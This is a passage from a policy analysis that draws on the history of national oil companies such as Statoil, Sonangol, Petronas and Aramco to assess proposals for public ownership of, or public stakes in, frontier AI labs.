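Johnsen's successor, Harald Norvik, lost his job in 1999 over the Åsgard field, where costs had risen from NOK 47 billion to NOK 64 billion, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The ministry removed the whole board that spring and sent parliament a white paper (*Norway's Storting to debate Åsgard cost*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1999). The 36 percent overrun was much smaller than Mongstad's, which was over 180 percent, but two projects are too few to tell whether Statoil had learned anything.

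PESD, the Stanford energy program that published Thurber and Istad's study, credits Norway with governance that could "curb Statoil's excesses as needed at a few key junctures". That seems fair for 1985, but at Mongstad and Åsgard, the people responsible were removed under the rules only after the cost overruns had happened.

### From Statoil to Equinor

Before he left, Norvik proposed selling some of Statoil's shares. He argued that full state ownership was a handicap abroad, where the company needed alliances with foreign firms that could not buy into it. In June 2001 the government sold about a fifth of Statoil on the Oslo and New York stock exchanges. It later sold more, and now owns 67 percent.

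Statoil's stock market listing created a conflict of interest. The company had been managing the state's direct share of the fields, and with private shareholders it might favor its own share over the state's. The government therefore set up Petoro, a separate state company that manages the direct share and doesn't operate any fields.

*Reforming National Oil Companies* (Heller, Mahdavi and Schreuder 2014), a guide from the Natural Resource Governance Institute, calls Statoil's listing a success. The company's investment and income rose, and its share price in Oslo more than doubled. But the oil price roughly quadrupled between 2001 and 2013, which would have helped Statoil under almost any governance rules.

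Norway still separates the three functions, though the directorate is now called the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, as the pipeline operator Gassco notes. KeyFacts Energy's *Energy History* (2025) describes Equinor as the largest oil and gas operator in Norway and a major supplier of energy to Europe. The company's size in Norway is weak evidence of good management, because for about twenty years the state gave it at least half of almost every new license.

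### Seven features of a well-run state company

Heller and colleagues studied twelve national oil companies and made nine recommendations. Lahn and colleagues drew on workshops with people from 23 oil-producing countries to derive five principles: clear roles, sustainable development, the means to do the job, accountability and transparency. The two lists overlap, and seven features cover most of their advice on running the company itself.

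| Feature | What it requires | Example from Heller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mandate | A list of the company's commercial and social tasks, and of what it may not do | Venezuela's PDVSA spent $4.35 billion on social programs in 2012 and $2.99 billion on oil operations |
| Secure funding | Money the company can count on for its investments | Nigeria's NNPC often can't pay its share of project costs |
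| Few state shareholders | One public body that votes the shares | Iran divides the votes among several branches of government |
| Professional board | Directors chosen for expertise | Petronas takes 6 of its 13 directors from leading outside firms |
| Merit hiring | Jobs and promotions based on performance | Saudi Aramco trains some of the region's top engineers |
| Published accounts | Public figures on revenue, costs and payments to the state | Petronas opened its books and sold over $19 billion in bonds |
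| Independent audit | Outside auditors whose reports are public | Nine of the twelve companies had outside auditors, and six published the reports |

The institute also recommends raising outside money through shares or bonds, and choosing a suitable level of parliamentary oversight. Heller and colleagues cite David Hults's finding that reviewing results afterwards, with real consequences for a company's leaders, works better than requiring many approvals in advance. But a later review can come too late to prevent a bad investment, as at Mongstad, where the money was already committed when the review began.

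Secure funding also needs a limit, because a company that keeps too much revenue can become a second treasury. In Angola, the International Monetary Fund found a gap of more than $31 billion in the state's accounts for 2007 to 2010. Much of it was money that Sonangol, the state oil company, had spent on the government's behalf outside the budget. Heller and colleagues therefore ask how much a company needs to invest and how much of the government's revenue passes through it. The case for letting a company keep its revenue is strongest when it has to invest heavily and the government doesn't depend on it for income, as in Norway.

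The seven features do not include strict separation of functions. Petronas, Sonangol and Ghana's GNPC all regulated their own industries, as Brazil's Petrobras did until 1997, and the institute gave none of the four a low performance rating. Heller had earlier helped test Norway's system on ten countries. He and his colleagues would take regulatory powers away from a company once it becomes a serious operator, because it then has much more to gain from bending the rules.

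### How good the evidence is

Heller and colleagues gave each company two ratings. The first is their own judgment, based on a detailed questionnaire, of how well the company met its government's goals. A company with modest goals can therefore outscore a more capable one. For example, Ghana's GNPC, which had helped the country reach its first oil production, was rated moderate, while Mexico's far more skilled Pemex was rated low. The second rating, from the 2013 Resource Governance Index, runs from 0 to 100 and mostly measures how much information is public.

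Four of the six companies that scored above 50 on the index were rated high on performance (Statoil, Petrobras, Petronas and Sonangol), compared with one of the six that scored 50 or less (Saudi Aramco). With only twelve companies, this is weak evidence for openness. If performance were unrelated to openness, a gap at least this large in openness's favor would occur by chance about one time in eight.

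Good performance could also lead to better governance, since a successful company has less to hide. Heller and colleagues knew how each company was governed when they judged its performance, which may have affected their ratings. They also report that state companies with listed shares averaged 80 on the index, against 46 for fully state-owned ones. But stock exchanges require disclosure, so the gap mostly reflects compliance with listing rules.

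Petrobras does not fit the institute's view well. The guide, published in July 2014, rated the company high on performance and satisfactory on accountability. Four months earlier, Brazilian police had begun the investigation that uncovered a huge bribery scheme there. Years of published accounts and outside audits had not revealed it.

The Chatham House principles rest on agreement among people who know the industry, many of whom worked for the governments and companies concerned. Statoil's history is better evidence than either list because it shows what happened after each rule changed. But it covers only one country, and Norway had a skilled civil service and strong opposition parties before it had any oil. Thurber and Istad give these much of the credit.

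### The case for public AI labs

Supporters of public AI labs care more about who decides what the labs build than about efficiency. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI. Schneier and Sanders blame market pressure, rather than the staff or the products, for turning both labs into that kind of company, and they think public ownership would return the labs to their original mission.

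A public lab could make its models open and answer to citizens instead of shareholders. It would refuse to promote brands for advertisers, train only on properly licensed data, and try to make AI useful to people instead of replacing them. Schneier and Sanders also expect it to waste less, because it could weigh the cost of each training run against its public benefit. Competing labs each pay for ever-larger runs, partly to impress investors.

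Proponents of this view cite America's public research in spaceflight and nuclear power, and public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. The American examples show that public institutions can do frontier research. None of the three foreign labs has produced a frontier model, so they show only that a state can run an AI lab on a smaller scale.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argue for public shareholdings in companies instead of full takeovers. They write that voters don't elect OpenAI's board or decide whether a model should favor engagement over accuracy. In their view, public shareholdings could aggregate what citizens want, much as markets aggregate what consumers buy. Public representatives on the board could reverse a manager's order to have coders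 produce misleading AI content for quick profit, and could also push for data centers to run on renewable energy.

The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* explains the thinking behind the tax in Bernie Sanders's bill, and it likewise presents public shares as a way to give citizens a voice inside the companies.

Money matters less to Wilkins and Tucker. They expect the government's shares to pay only tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations, far below the $340 billion a year needed for the dividend Bernie Sanders promised. They also like that government shareholding works quickly. Within months of gaining partial control over U.S. Steel, the Trump administration made the company reopen a unionized plant in Granite City, Illinois. Thierer cites U.S. Steel as a warning, but Wilkins and Tucker count the reopening in favor of public stakes, so better data on the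 plant's costs would not settle their disagreement.

They concede that an administration might misuse the government's shares, either by deferring to management on everything or by using its votes to enrich the president's family. Their remedies are congressional oversight of how the government votes, anti-corruption rules, and reform of campaign finance and the courts. They would not wait for a better government, because AI is moving too fast and a later administration could improve on a flawed program. Roosevelt did this during the New Deal with the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender and investor he inherited from Hoover.

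Some people who worry about corporate power disagree. *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, calls government stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable".

### Which features the AI proposals include

Both essays leave large gaps, although neither is a detailed plan and some features may be missing only for lack of space.

| Feature | Schneier and Sanders | Wilkins and Tucker |
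|---|---|---|
| Clear mandate | Partly: firm bans on some practices, but a very broad main goal | No: the goals would depend on who wins elections |
| Secure funding | Not for the lab; fees for the computing utility | Not discussed; private investors would remain |
| Few state shareholders | No: Congress oversees the labs, and local or regional bodies own the data centers | Left open |
| Professional board | Not discussed | Public board seats, with no test of expertise |
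| Merit hiring | Not discussed, beyond civil-service pay | Not discussed |
| Published accounts | A general promise of transparency | Not discussed, but listed companies must publish them |
| Independent audit | Not discussed | Not discussed, but listed companies must have one |

Funding is the most serious gap in Schneier and Sanders's plan. A frontier lab needs enormous investment and would supply a small share of federal revenue, so under Heller and colleagues' test it should keep what it earns. An ordinary federal agency depends on Congress for its budget, and in autumn 2025 Congress let funding for much of the government lapse for 43 days. Unreliable budget transfers have caused similar trouble for Iran's state oil company. A lab that plans its chips and training runs years ahead would need a multi-year budget or its own income.

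Wilkins and Tucker's plan conflicts with the oil advice more directly. In the best-performing companies that Heller and colleagues studied, professional managers and directors, not politicians, made the key business decisions. Wilkins and Tucker want public representatives on the board because those representatives would change such decisions. As a partial compromise, one public shareholder could set a few published goals, such as renewable power for data centers, and leave the rest to managers. But government directors could then no longer reverse individual product decisions, and that power is much of what Wilkins and Tucker hope to gain.

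Supporters of this view cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which uses its votes to limit executive pay and promote the hiring of women. But the fund applies general policies to more than 7,000 companies, usually as a small shareholder, which is very different from steering a single lab with half its shares. *Explaining State Ownership in Listed Companies in Norway* describes a national compromise in which Norwegians trust the state as a passive owner but distrust it as an active industrialist.

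Their proposal for Congress could fit the advice for national oil companies, depending on the details. They want Congress to oversee the government's shareholder votes as it oversees regulations, which it mostly reviews after agencies have written them. If Congress had to approve each vote in advance, the lab would face the kind of delay Hults warns about. Bernie Sanders's bill does better on this point because it has a single commission, but its five unranked goals are a poor mandate.

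Neither essay proposes an equivalent of Norway's directorate, which would be a technical body outside the lab with researchers who could judge the lab's spending and safety tests. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026) rejects self-regulation by AI companies and calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society, but that would not by itself supply the expertise. The voluntary 30-day model reviews that began in 2026 are a possible starting point. Norway's task was easier because it created its directorate in the same year as Statoil, when the company had little money and no oil. An American directorate would have to recruit its experts from the same small pool as labs already worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

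## The view that politics decides whether the rules hold

Development agencies came to recommend Norway's three separate bodies to countries that had neither its skilled civil service nor its rival parties. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, compared ten oil-producing countries to test this advice. They concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating policy, regulation and commercial operations. Where separation worked, the country had both strong political competition and high institutional capacity, meaning competent ministries, regulators and courts.

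If this view is right, a government that copies Norway's rules without Norway's politics may gain nothing from them. It may even do harm by spreading its few competent people across too many offices.

### Ten countries and two conditions

According to PESD's *Should oil-producing countries emulate the "Norwegian Model"?*, the comparison draws on Stanford's larger project on national oil companies. An earlier version covered eight countries, only some of which had tried to separate the three functions, so the researchers could check whether separation and success went together.

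They judged how well each country's whole oil sector performed, not only its state company. A producing country does well if its rules encourage efficient production, the state gets a fair share of the revenue, and officials monitor the companies effectively. Building up local expertise also counts if the government has that goal. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, the eight-country version of the study, acknowledges that these criteria do not cover whether citizens end up healthier or richer. Heller and Marcel (2012) took some of their criteria in *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* from this study.

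Capacity matters because expertise is scarce. Suppose a country has 30 people who can judge an oil company's plans, and reviewing the plan for a large field takes 20 of them. If the government divides them equally among a ministry, a regulator and a state company, each body gets 10 and none can do the review. One body with all 30 could do it, though it would sometimes review its own plans.

Political competition encourages oversight of state companies, but it also makes leaders impatient. Opposition parties gain from exposing a badly run state company, and a governing party that expects to lose power has a reason to want a regulator its successors can't abuse. But a president who faces election every four years, with even odds each time, has a one-in-four chance of still being in office in ten years, while an unchallenged ruler can expect to be there when today's exploration and training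 produce results.

| | Strong competition for office | Unchallenged leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Norway: separation works | Malaysia until 2018: one body can do everything, but a political change may upset it |
| **Low capacity** | Nigeria: the hardest case, where neither arrangement works well | Angola until 2017: better to keep the functions together until capacity grows |

The eight-country version names Nigeria as the hardest case. Its leaders lack the skilled people to make three bodies work, and they can't give one body sole control of oil because too many rivals can interfere. The researchers advise such countries to build technical and institutional capacity gradually. Angola and Malaysia fall into the other two categories because a single party or coalition governed each for decades, but Angola's ministries were much weaker than Malaysia's.

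The ten countries are spread over four cells, with two or three in each, and Thurber and colleagues found the pattern in the same cases it is supposed to explain. Evidence from other countries therefore counts for more.

### What happened when other countries copied Norway

Heller and Marcel studied a dozen cases in which a country with little capacity chose how to run its oil. Three of these, Angola, Brazil and Nigeria, are also in Stanford's company studies, so this is only partly a new test. Heller and Marcel found that countries did better technically and economically when they concentrated resources in the state company. A state company can usually set its own pay and promote on merit, so it can hire good people more easily than a ministry can.

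But concentrating powers in a state company does not guarantee good performance. Liberia gave its state company, NOCAL, nearly all the powers that Angola gave Sonangol. NOCAL licensed large areas to firms with little money or experience, and no one drilled a well in the country for more than 25 years. Heller and Marcel gave it 2 out of 5 for technical and economic performance. Ghana's company, with similar powers in practice, got 4 for performance but only 2 for accountability. The auditor-general checked its books, but the public never saw the results.

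A country can also concentrate the functions first and separate them later. Brazil let Petrobras dominate its oil industry from 1954 until 1997, when the country created an independent regulator. By then Petrobras could operate to a high standard, other institutions had grown stronger, and Brazil was a democracy. Algeria tried to separate the functions in 2005 with weaker institutions. On the World Bank's scale for regulatory quality, which runs from -2.5 to 2.5, Algeria scored -0.43 and Brazil had scored 0.41. The Algerian reform met wide opposition, and many executives at the state company took it as an insult to their record.

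Hickey and Mohan (2021) provide a more independent test in *Assessing the Impact of the Oil Governance Agenda on Africa's New Producers*. They followed Ghana, Kenya, Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda from 2006 to 2019, as all five broadly adopted the Norwegian system. The reforms were as likely to weaken the countries' ability to govern oil as to improve it. New agencies with well-paid posts took the best staff from the ministries, and the separate bodies then struggled to coordinate. Performance held up or improved only where a competent oil unit already existed.

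Their results also refine the theory by showing that the unity of the ruling elite mattered in these countries. Where the elite was divided, each new agency gave its factions another source of money to fight over. This can happen even when the president is safe from the opposition, so counting parties or elections isn't enough to place a country in the table.

Doric and Dimovski (2018), in *Managing petroleum sector performance*, are more enthusiastic about separation. They studied ten European countries and recommend it for stable democracies, so they differ from Thurber and colleagues only in tone. Their sample is weak evidence on performance, since it includes Malta, which has never produced oil commercially. They also cite Kemal's (2016) estimate that a country raises its domestic income by around 10 percent when it creates a separate regulator and makes its oil company purely a business.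 That would be a very large effect for an administrative reform, and Kemal suggested that it may depend on political conditions.

### Three ways to supervise a state company

Separating the functions is only one part of supervision. In *Hybrid governance* (2011), David Hults describes how most states mix three sets of controls. Some come from private business, such as a board, a shareholders' meeting and dividends. Others come from public administration, such as a legislature approving the company's budget as it would an agency's. The third set is regulation of the company, and some states also use the company to regulate everyone else.

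The AI proposals rely on different parts of this mix. Bernie Sanders's bill uses shares and board seats, Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have Congress oversee the labs as public institutions, and soft nationalization uses regulation. Each can fail for a political reason. A board seat is of little use if the president gives it to a friend, and Congress can use budget approval to demand a data center in a particular district.

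Hults also notes that many state-owned companies lose money, while national oil companies usually bring in large rents and hold much of the state's technical expertise. Officials who depend on a company for both will struggle to discipline it. A ruler with enough power can still discipline it, which helps explain how some companies with few formal checks stayed competent.

### Saudi Aramco and the royal family

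Saudi Arabia's staged purchase of Aramco changed little inside the company at first. The American owners continued to supply managers and engineers. Ali al-Naimi became Aramco's first Saudi president in 1984 and also became chief executive in 1988, replacing an American. He had joined as an office boy in 1947, and Aramco had sent him to study at Lehigh and Stanford. The company had been training Saudis for decades by the time the state bought its first shares.

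Saudi Arabia had another state oil company, Petromin, which it founded in 1962 and meant to be its national champion. The political scientist Steffen Hertog, in a 2008 history of Petromin, describes how it lost that role through inefficiency and political interference. Aramco absorbed the remains of Petromin's refining business in 1993. Both companies operated under the same kings and legal system, so these can't explain why only Aramco thrived. Aramco had better managers from the start, and the royal family protected them because Aramco's oil paid for almost everything else.

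This makes Saudi Arabia hard to place in the table. Its leaders were unchallenged, but much of the state's capacity was inside Aramco, which is also why kings gave the company jobs unrelated to oil. In *Doubling down*, Heller (2017) uses Aramco as his example of a company that builds public infrastructure. King Abdullah, for instance, had it build a science university, which opened in 2009.

The protection depends on the ruler's wishes, and these have shifted. Until 2019 no member of the royal family had been oil minister. That year a half-brother of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman took the post, and the head of the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund became Aramco's chairman. Aramco also agreed to buy the fund's 70 percent stake in SABIC, a chemicals maker, for $69 billion, which gave the fund cash for the crown prince's projects. None of this has ruined the company, which earned more than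 $100 billion in 2024. But if the crown prince made a demand that would ruin it, no Saudi regulator or opposition party could block him.

### Sonangol before and after 2017

Angola became independent in 1975 and was in civil war for most of the next 27 years. Heller and Marcel put its capacity at the bottom of their scale. Even so, Sonangol, the state company founded in 1976, became an effective regulator that foreign oil companies took seriously. The government concentrated its few trained people there. These staff awarded licenses, supervised projects and bargained hard over costs, while foreign companies did the drilling. In the early years, Cuban soldiers sent to defend the Marxist government guarded the facilities of the American company Gulf Oil.

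Sonangol's leaders answered almost only to the president's office. They gave the president accurate, audited figures but told the public very little. Heller and Marcel gave the arrangement 3 out of 5 for accountability, averaging good internal records with dreadful public ones. Sonangol succeeded only in a narrow sense, since most Angolans stayed poor throughout.

Thurber and colleagues warned that an arrangement like this "may not be robust against political changes". Six years later, in September 2017, João Lourenço succeeded José Eduardo dos Santos, who had been Angola's president since 1979. Dos Santos had appointed his daughter Isabel to run Sonangol in June 2016, when low oil prices had left the company short of money. Lourenço dismissed her in November 2017. In February 2019 his government created a new agency to take over licensing and supervision from Sonangol.

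The old system lasted less than a year and a half under the new president, Lourenço. The warning was correct but incomplete, because the decline had begun under the ruler who had protected Sonangol for decades. No institution could stop that ruler from handing the company to a relative. Lourenço's reversal of that decision was fortunate, but no institution could have stopped it either.

It is harder to say whether the new system works better. Angola produced about 1.8 million barrels a day in 2015 and about 1.1 million in 2023. The reform explains little of that fall, since the big deepwater fields were aging and companies had cut exploration after the 2014 price crash. Lourenço belongs to dos Santos's party, which has governed since independence. Angola now has a separate regulator, but it lacks the political competition that helped protect Norway's.

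### Petronas and Nigeria's NNPC

Malaysia and Nigeria are both federations and former British colonies, and both founded their state oil companies in the 1970s. Malaysia let its company, Petronas, regulate the industry, while Nigeria on paper had a separate regulator, the Department of Petroleum Resources. But Heller and colleagues report that a subsidiary of Nigeria's state company, NNPC, made many of the regulator's decisions.

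Petronas became one of the world's most capable state companies, partly by entering foreign markets that other firms thought too risky. NNPC never settled on a commercial strategy. It spent heavily on joint ventures with foreign companies and on refineries that barely worked, and it managed Nigeria's fuel subsidies.

Politics fits the contrast between Petronas and NNPC better than the formal rules do. One coalition governed Malaysia from independence in 1957 until 2018, and Hassan Marican ran Petronas for 15 of those years. NNPC was on its nineteenth chief by 2019, 42 years after it was founded. A manager who expects to last two years has little reason to start a ten-year training program. But soldiers ruled Nigeria for much of that time, so the explanation works only if "political competition" includes coups and regional rivalry as well as elections. That definition is so broad that a researcher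 could easily label a country competitive after seeing its oil company fail.

Both countries have since changed in ways that test the theory. Malaysia's ruling coalition lost the 2018 election, and four prime ministers took office between then and 2022. The government elected in 2018 took a special dividend of 30 billion ringgit from Petronas in 2019, on top of a regular 24 billion, largely to pay overdue tax refunds. Since 2024 Petronas has also been in dispute with the state of Sarawak, whose government wants its own company to control the local gas trade. Sarawak's parties have a strong bargaining position because federal coalitions need their seats.

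Petronas has stayed competent so far. In June 2025 it announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, which a company run for patronage would find very hard to do. Malaysia now has competitive politics and fairly capable institutions, much like Norway, but Petronas still regulates much of its own industry. If the theory is right, the case for an independent regulator is stronger than it was in the 1990s.

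Nigeria moved the other way and adopted the recommended rules. A 2021 law created two new regulators, and in 2022 NNPC became a company under ordinary corporate law. In April 2025 President Bola Tinubu replaced NNPC's chief executive and whole board, and chose a former Shell manager to run it. A month later the Port Harcourt refinery shut down again, six months after reopening after a $1.5 billion repair program. The heads of both regulators resigned in December 2025. The new managers may turn out to be good, and five years is too short to call the law a failure. But the president could still change the company's leadership at will, and its refineries had not recovered.

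### Copper in Chile and Zambia

State mining companies offer a rough check from outside the oil industry. Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalize the large copper mines in 1971. Codelco, which has run them since 1976, survived a military dictatorship and several changes of government after democracy returned in 1990. In 2009 Chile replaced the government ministers on Codelco's board with professional directors. This history is roughly what the theory predicts for a country with strong institutions and competitive politics.

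Chile's politics still cost Codelco a great deal of money. A law gave the armed forces 10 percent of the company's copper export revenue, and Congress didn't repeal it until 2019, almost 30 years after the dictatorship ended. Governments of both left and right took most of the profits, so the company borrowed to renew its aging mines. Output fell from about 1.7 million tonnes in 2015 to about 1.3 million in 2023. Patronage isn't needed to explain this decline, since the treasury took money before the mines could spare it.

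Zambia took 51 percent of its copper mines in 1970. President Kenneth Kaunda banned opposition parties soon afterwards and governed until 1991. Much like Angola, Zambia had an unchallenged leader, little capacity and one dominant company, but its copper output fell from over 700,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s to about 250,000 in 2000. The mines also ran hospitals, schools and town services, and the copper price collapsed in 1974.

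Kaunda needed copper revenue as badly as Angola's rulers needed oil revenue, so his security in office can't explain the difference. A better explanation may be who did the technical work. Zambia ended its management contracts with the former owners in 1973, while Angola left most drilling to foreign firms, and Aramco kept its American managers for years. Nigeria also kept foreign operators and still did badly, which suggests keeping the experts helps but isn't enough.

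### Where China and the United States belong

China has capable ministries and its leaders face no competitive elections, so it belongs with Malaysia before 2018. It turned its oil ministries into companies in the 1980s, and the Communist Party chooses their heads. These companies supply a huge economy, though Heller also uses one of them, CNPC, as his example of a company that provides jobs on a large scale. They are vulnerable to struggles inside the party. After 2012, an anti-corruption campaign removed several CNPC executives with ties to Zhou Yongkang, who had once run the company and had become the country's security chief. The theory predicts that if Beijing nationalized a lab such as DeepSeek, the lab could stay competent without an independent regulator as long as party leaders cared more about its models than about the loyalty of its managers.

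Like Norway, the United States changes governments regularly and has courts, auditors and tax collectors that are capable by world standards. But a government can be good at most things while its officials know little about one industry, so Heller and Marcel score three kinds of capacity: how well the state administers in general, how educated the population is, and how well officials understand the oil industry. They call a country low-capacity only if it scores 1 or 2 out of 5 on at least two of these. By that rule, the United States could score 1 on officials' understanding of AI and still not count as low-capacity.

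The third score matters most for supervising a lab. On Heller and Marcel's scale, a government gets 3 if it has some established expertise but relies on its commercial partners when it decides on projects. It gets 4 if experienced specialists staff the responsible agency. The United States probably deserves a 2 or a 3 for frontier AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the civilian body that tests advanced models. Congress gave its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had more than $900 million that year, and it stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The National Security Agency and the national laboratories employ many more technical experts than the center, but those experts mostly know about codes, weapons and scientific computing.

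If that doesn't change, the theory puts the United States in Nigeria's cell for AI. The president and Congress share power, and neither could take sole charge of a lab for long. A separate regulator would exist, but its staff would have to ask the lab's researchers which tests to run and what the results meant. The lab would then do much of the regulating, as NNPC did in Nigeria. Every few years a new administration would bring different goals and its own candidates for the top jobs. Under the Sanders bill, the president could remove members of the AI commission only for cause, but the Supreme Court has weakened that kind of protection since 2020.

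The comparison with Nigeria has limits. Heller and Marcel note that a well-educated population can acquire specialist skills faster, and the United States has plenty of money and universities. It has also built this kind of expertise before. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, when the government had almost three decades of experience. Brazil did something similar with Petrobras.

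In AI, however, the private labs have most of the experts. For hard cases, the researchers advise building capacity first, which would mean hiring for a technical agency for several years before the government took a controlling stake. Heller and Marcel suggest borrowing outside expertise in the meantime, which for AI could mean independent testing groups or Britain's AI Security Institute. Hickey and Mohan's findings suggest a risk that a new, better-paid agency would recruit its staff from the few federal offices that already understand the technology.

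A government that nationalized a lab first would also get its experts. The lab would then hold most of the state's knowledge of AI, much as Sonangol held Angola's knowledge of oil. The oil record suggests that a country in that position should let the company regulate the industry for a while. In the United States, that would mean a nationalized OpenAI setting safety rules for Anthropic and approving its own models, and the next president could replace the people in charge of both.

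## The view that oil is a poor comparison for AI

Critics of the oil comparison doubt that the history of national oil companies is a useful guide to nationalized AI labs, because a lab depends more on keeping its researchers. Angola still had its oil after its president dismissed the head of Sonangol in 2017. If an American president dismissed the head of a nationalized OpenAI and its researchers left in protest, the government would keep the data centers and the current models, but competitors would soon have better models.

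### Where the two industries differ

An oil field keeps its value for decades. Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, found the offshore Tupi field in 2006 and has produced oil there commercially since 2010. The field has yielded 4 billion barrels of oil equivalent (a measure that also counts gas), according to JPT's *Petrobras’ Tupi Asset Reaches 4 Billion BOE, Marking 20 Years of Operations*. Offshore Engineer's *The journey from Tupi to Lula* put the recoverable total at 8.3 billion, so about half of that is still in the ground.

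Frontier models lose value much faster than oil does. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well and was free for anyone to download. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) uses R1 to argue that training large models gives a company no lasting advantage. Grogan puts R1's training cost at under $6 million, which is too low because it covers only the final training run of the underlying base model and leaves out earlier research and staff. Grogan also claims that open models have caught up with the frontier, but as of December 2026 the best of them were some months behind. A lead is therefore worth something, but a lab has to keep renewing it.

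Suppose a government stopped investing in both an oil field and a lab for two years. If the field's output fell by 8 percent a year, it would still produce 85 percent as much as before. The lab would be selling a two-year-old model against newer ones, some of them free.

Oil states can also hire outside firms for skills they lack. The energy lawyer James (2011) points out in *Strategic Alliances Between National and International Oil Companies* that oilfield service companies and project managers sell many of the services that private oil companies offer. Some of these firms ask whether a state company that hires them needs a private oil company at all. If Pemex loses its best drilling engineers, for example, it can pay Halliburton to drill the well.

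No such company trains frontier models for clients that have lost their researchers. Chipmakers and cloud providers sell the equipment, and contractors label data, but the labs have most of the knowledge needed to turn these into a frontier model. A nationalized lab that lost its staff would have to ask a competitor for help or download an open model. Grogan argues that a government holding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can use the model on its own terms because no vendor can withdraw it. The weights would keep government services running on a model some months behind the best, but they wouldn't enable the government to build the next one.

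Taking over a frontier lab today might also mostly bring a government expenses, whereas taking over an oil field in the 1970s brought it income. Prospect, a British magazine, describes sovereign wealth funds as a way to manage a budget surplus or windfall, often from commodities. Norway's fund, which the Hoover Institution values at roughly $2 trillion, grew out of oil income. Frontier labs, by contrast, have mostly been raising money. By Grogan's count, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, $13 billion that September and $30 billion in February 2026, before the $81 billion share sale in November. Grogan estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019 and about $500 million to train GPT-4.5, released in early 2025.

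This could change. Investors who valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion must have expected it to eventually earn far more than it spends. If they are right, a government that owned the company in 2035 would face many of the same temptations as an oil state. But Schneier and Sanders note that some people question whether the labs will ever be sustainably profitable. If they never are, a nationalized lab would be more like a national airline that needs a rescue every few years.

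Finally, an oil company's mistakes mostly cause local harm. When a Nigerian refinery breaks down, drivers in Brazil don't notice, but a flaw in a popular AI model can affect users in every country on the same day. Oil does cause global harm through climate change, but that harm comes from burning the product as intended, whoever owns the company. In a second essay against government stakes, R Street adds that people use AI's output to form beliefs and make decisions, so political pressure on a lab could affect what the public believes.

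Some of these differences make nationalizing a lab look worse than nationalizing oil, and others make it look better. Chile's governments took most of Codelco's profits for decades, and the company still mines over a million tonnes of copper a year. A lab that lost its investment budget might fall behind within a year, so political interference would probably damage a lab faster than it has damaged oil companies. But a lab that loses money gives politicians less to take, so oil's worst cases of plunder are less relevant for now.

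Fast competition would also help the owner judge the lab's performance. An official without engineers can't tell what a well should cost, but anyone can see when a lab's new model scores below its competitors on public tests. The official still couldn't learn from the scores whether the lab had wasted money or skipped a safety check.

### Why states leave risky work to private companies

Much of the oil business is routine, and its closest equivalent to training a frontier model is drilling where nobody has drilled before. *On the State's Choice of Oil Company* (Nolan and Thurber, 2010) argues that risk strongly affects whether a state uses its own company or a private one. *Risk Attitudes Shape National Oil Company Strategies* (Thurber and Hults) explains that risk means both the chance of a bad outcome and the size of the loss.

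Suppose an exploration well costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding oil worth $700 million. Drilling it earns $40 million on average. But a country that can afford only three such wells has a 51 percent chance of finding nothing and losing $300 million. A company that drills 30 such wells around the world has about a 1-in-800 chance of finding nothing.

Thurber argues in *The Roots of NOC-IOC Cooperation* that private companies also have a stronger reason to handle risk carefully, because they face threats of takeover and bankruptcy that state companies largely escape. On this view, states invite private companies in when the risk is high and rely on their own companies once it falls. The oil exporters of the 1970s fit this pattern in one respect, since they took over giant fields that foreign companies had already found and developed.

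Nolan and Thurber tested the idea in three ways. They reviewed the events that led to the nationalizations of the early 1970s, traced changes of ownership in the British and Norwegian parts of the North Sea, and analyzed companies' exploration behavior with data from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. All three results were broadly consistent with the idea, though other factors also mattered. In PESD's *Energy Working Group Talk* (2010), which gives more detail on the statistics, Thurber looked at which companies operated exploration wells in the 1970s and 1980s and found statistical support for the idea in deep water.

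This shows who did the drilling but not who would have done it best. A government might have chosen a private company because it was short of cash, or because the company already had a suitable rig. The Stanford program behind the research also received substantial core funding from BP, a private company that benefits if governments believe they need such companies for difficult work. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent test.

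Thurber compared 194 joint oil and gas projects from 1990 to 2011, some between two state companies and others between a state company and a private one. After he controlled for how long each project had been running, those with two state companies were 23 percentage points less likely to have anything physical in place. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 10 to 37 points. Some of the state-to-state deals may also have been diplomatic gestures that nobody was in a hurry to carry out. Thurber found fewer reports of bad outcomes in these projects, but that may only mean that the press knew less about them.

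If the argument holds for AI, governments can be expected to leave frontier research to private labs while it is risky and take over when the risk falls. The American government's interest in small stakes so far fits that prediction. But an oil field was still valuable after the risk had gone, whereas by the time training a given kind of model becomes routine and low-risk, several companies may be giving similar models away.

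The argument also bears on how a government should invest. A government that bought one lab would be like the country with three wells, dependent on a few large bets by one group of researchers. Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public half of every large lab, which would let the public profit from whichever approach worked. That would spread the financial risk, but it would also let one political commission influence all the approaches.

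### How Petrobras reached deep water

Petrobras is the main counterexample to Nolan and Thurber's argument. It began operations in 1954 with no meaningful reserves and little expertise, according to *Brazil's Petrobras* (2012), a chapter in the Stanford volume on national oil companies. The company later became a world leader in deepwater oil.

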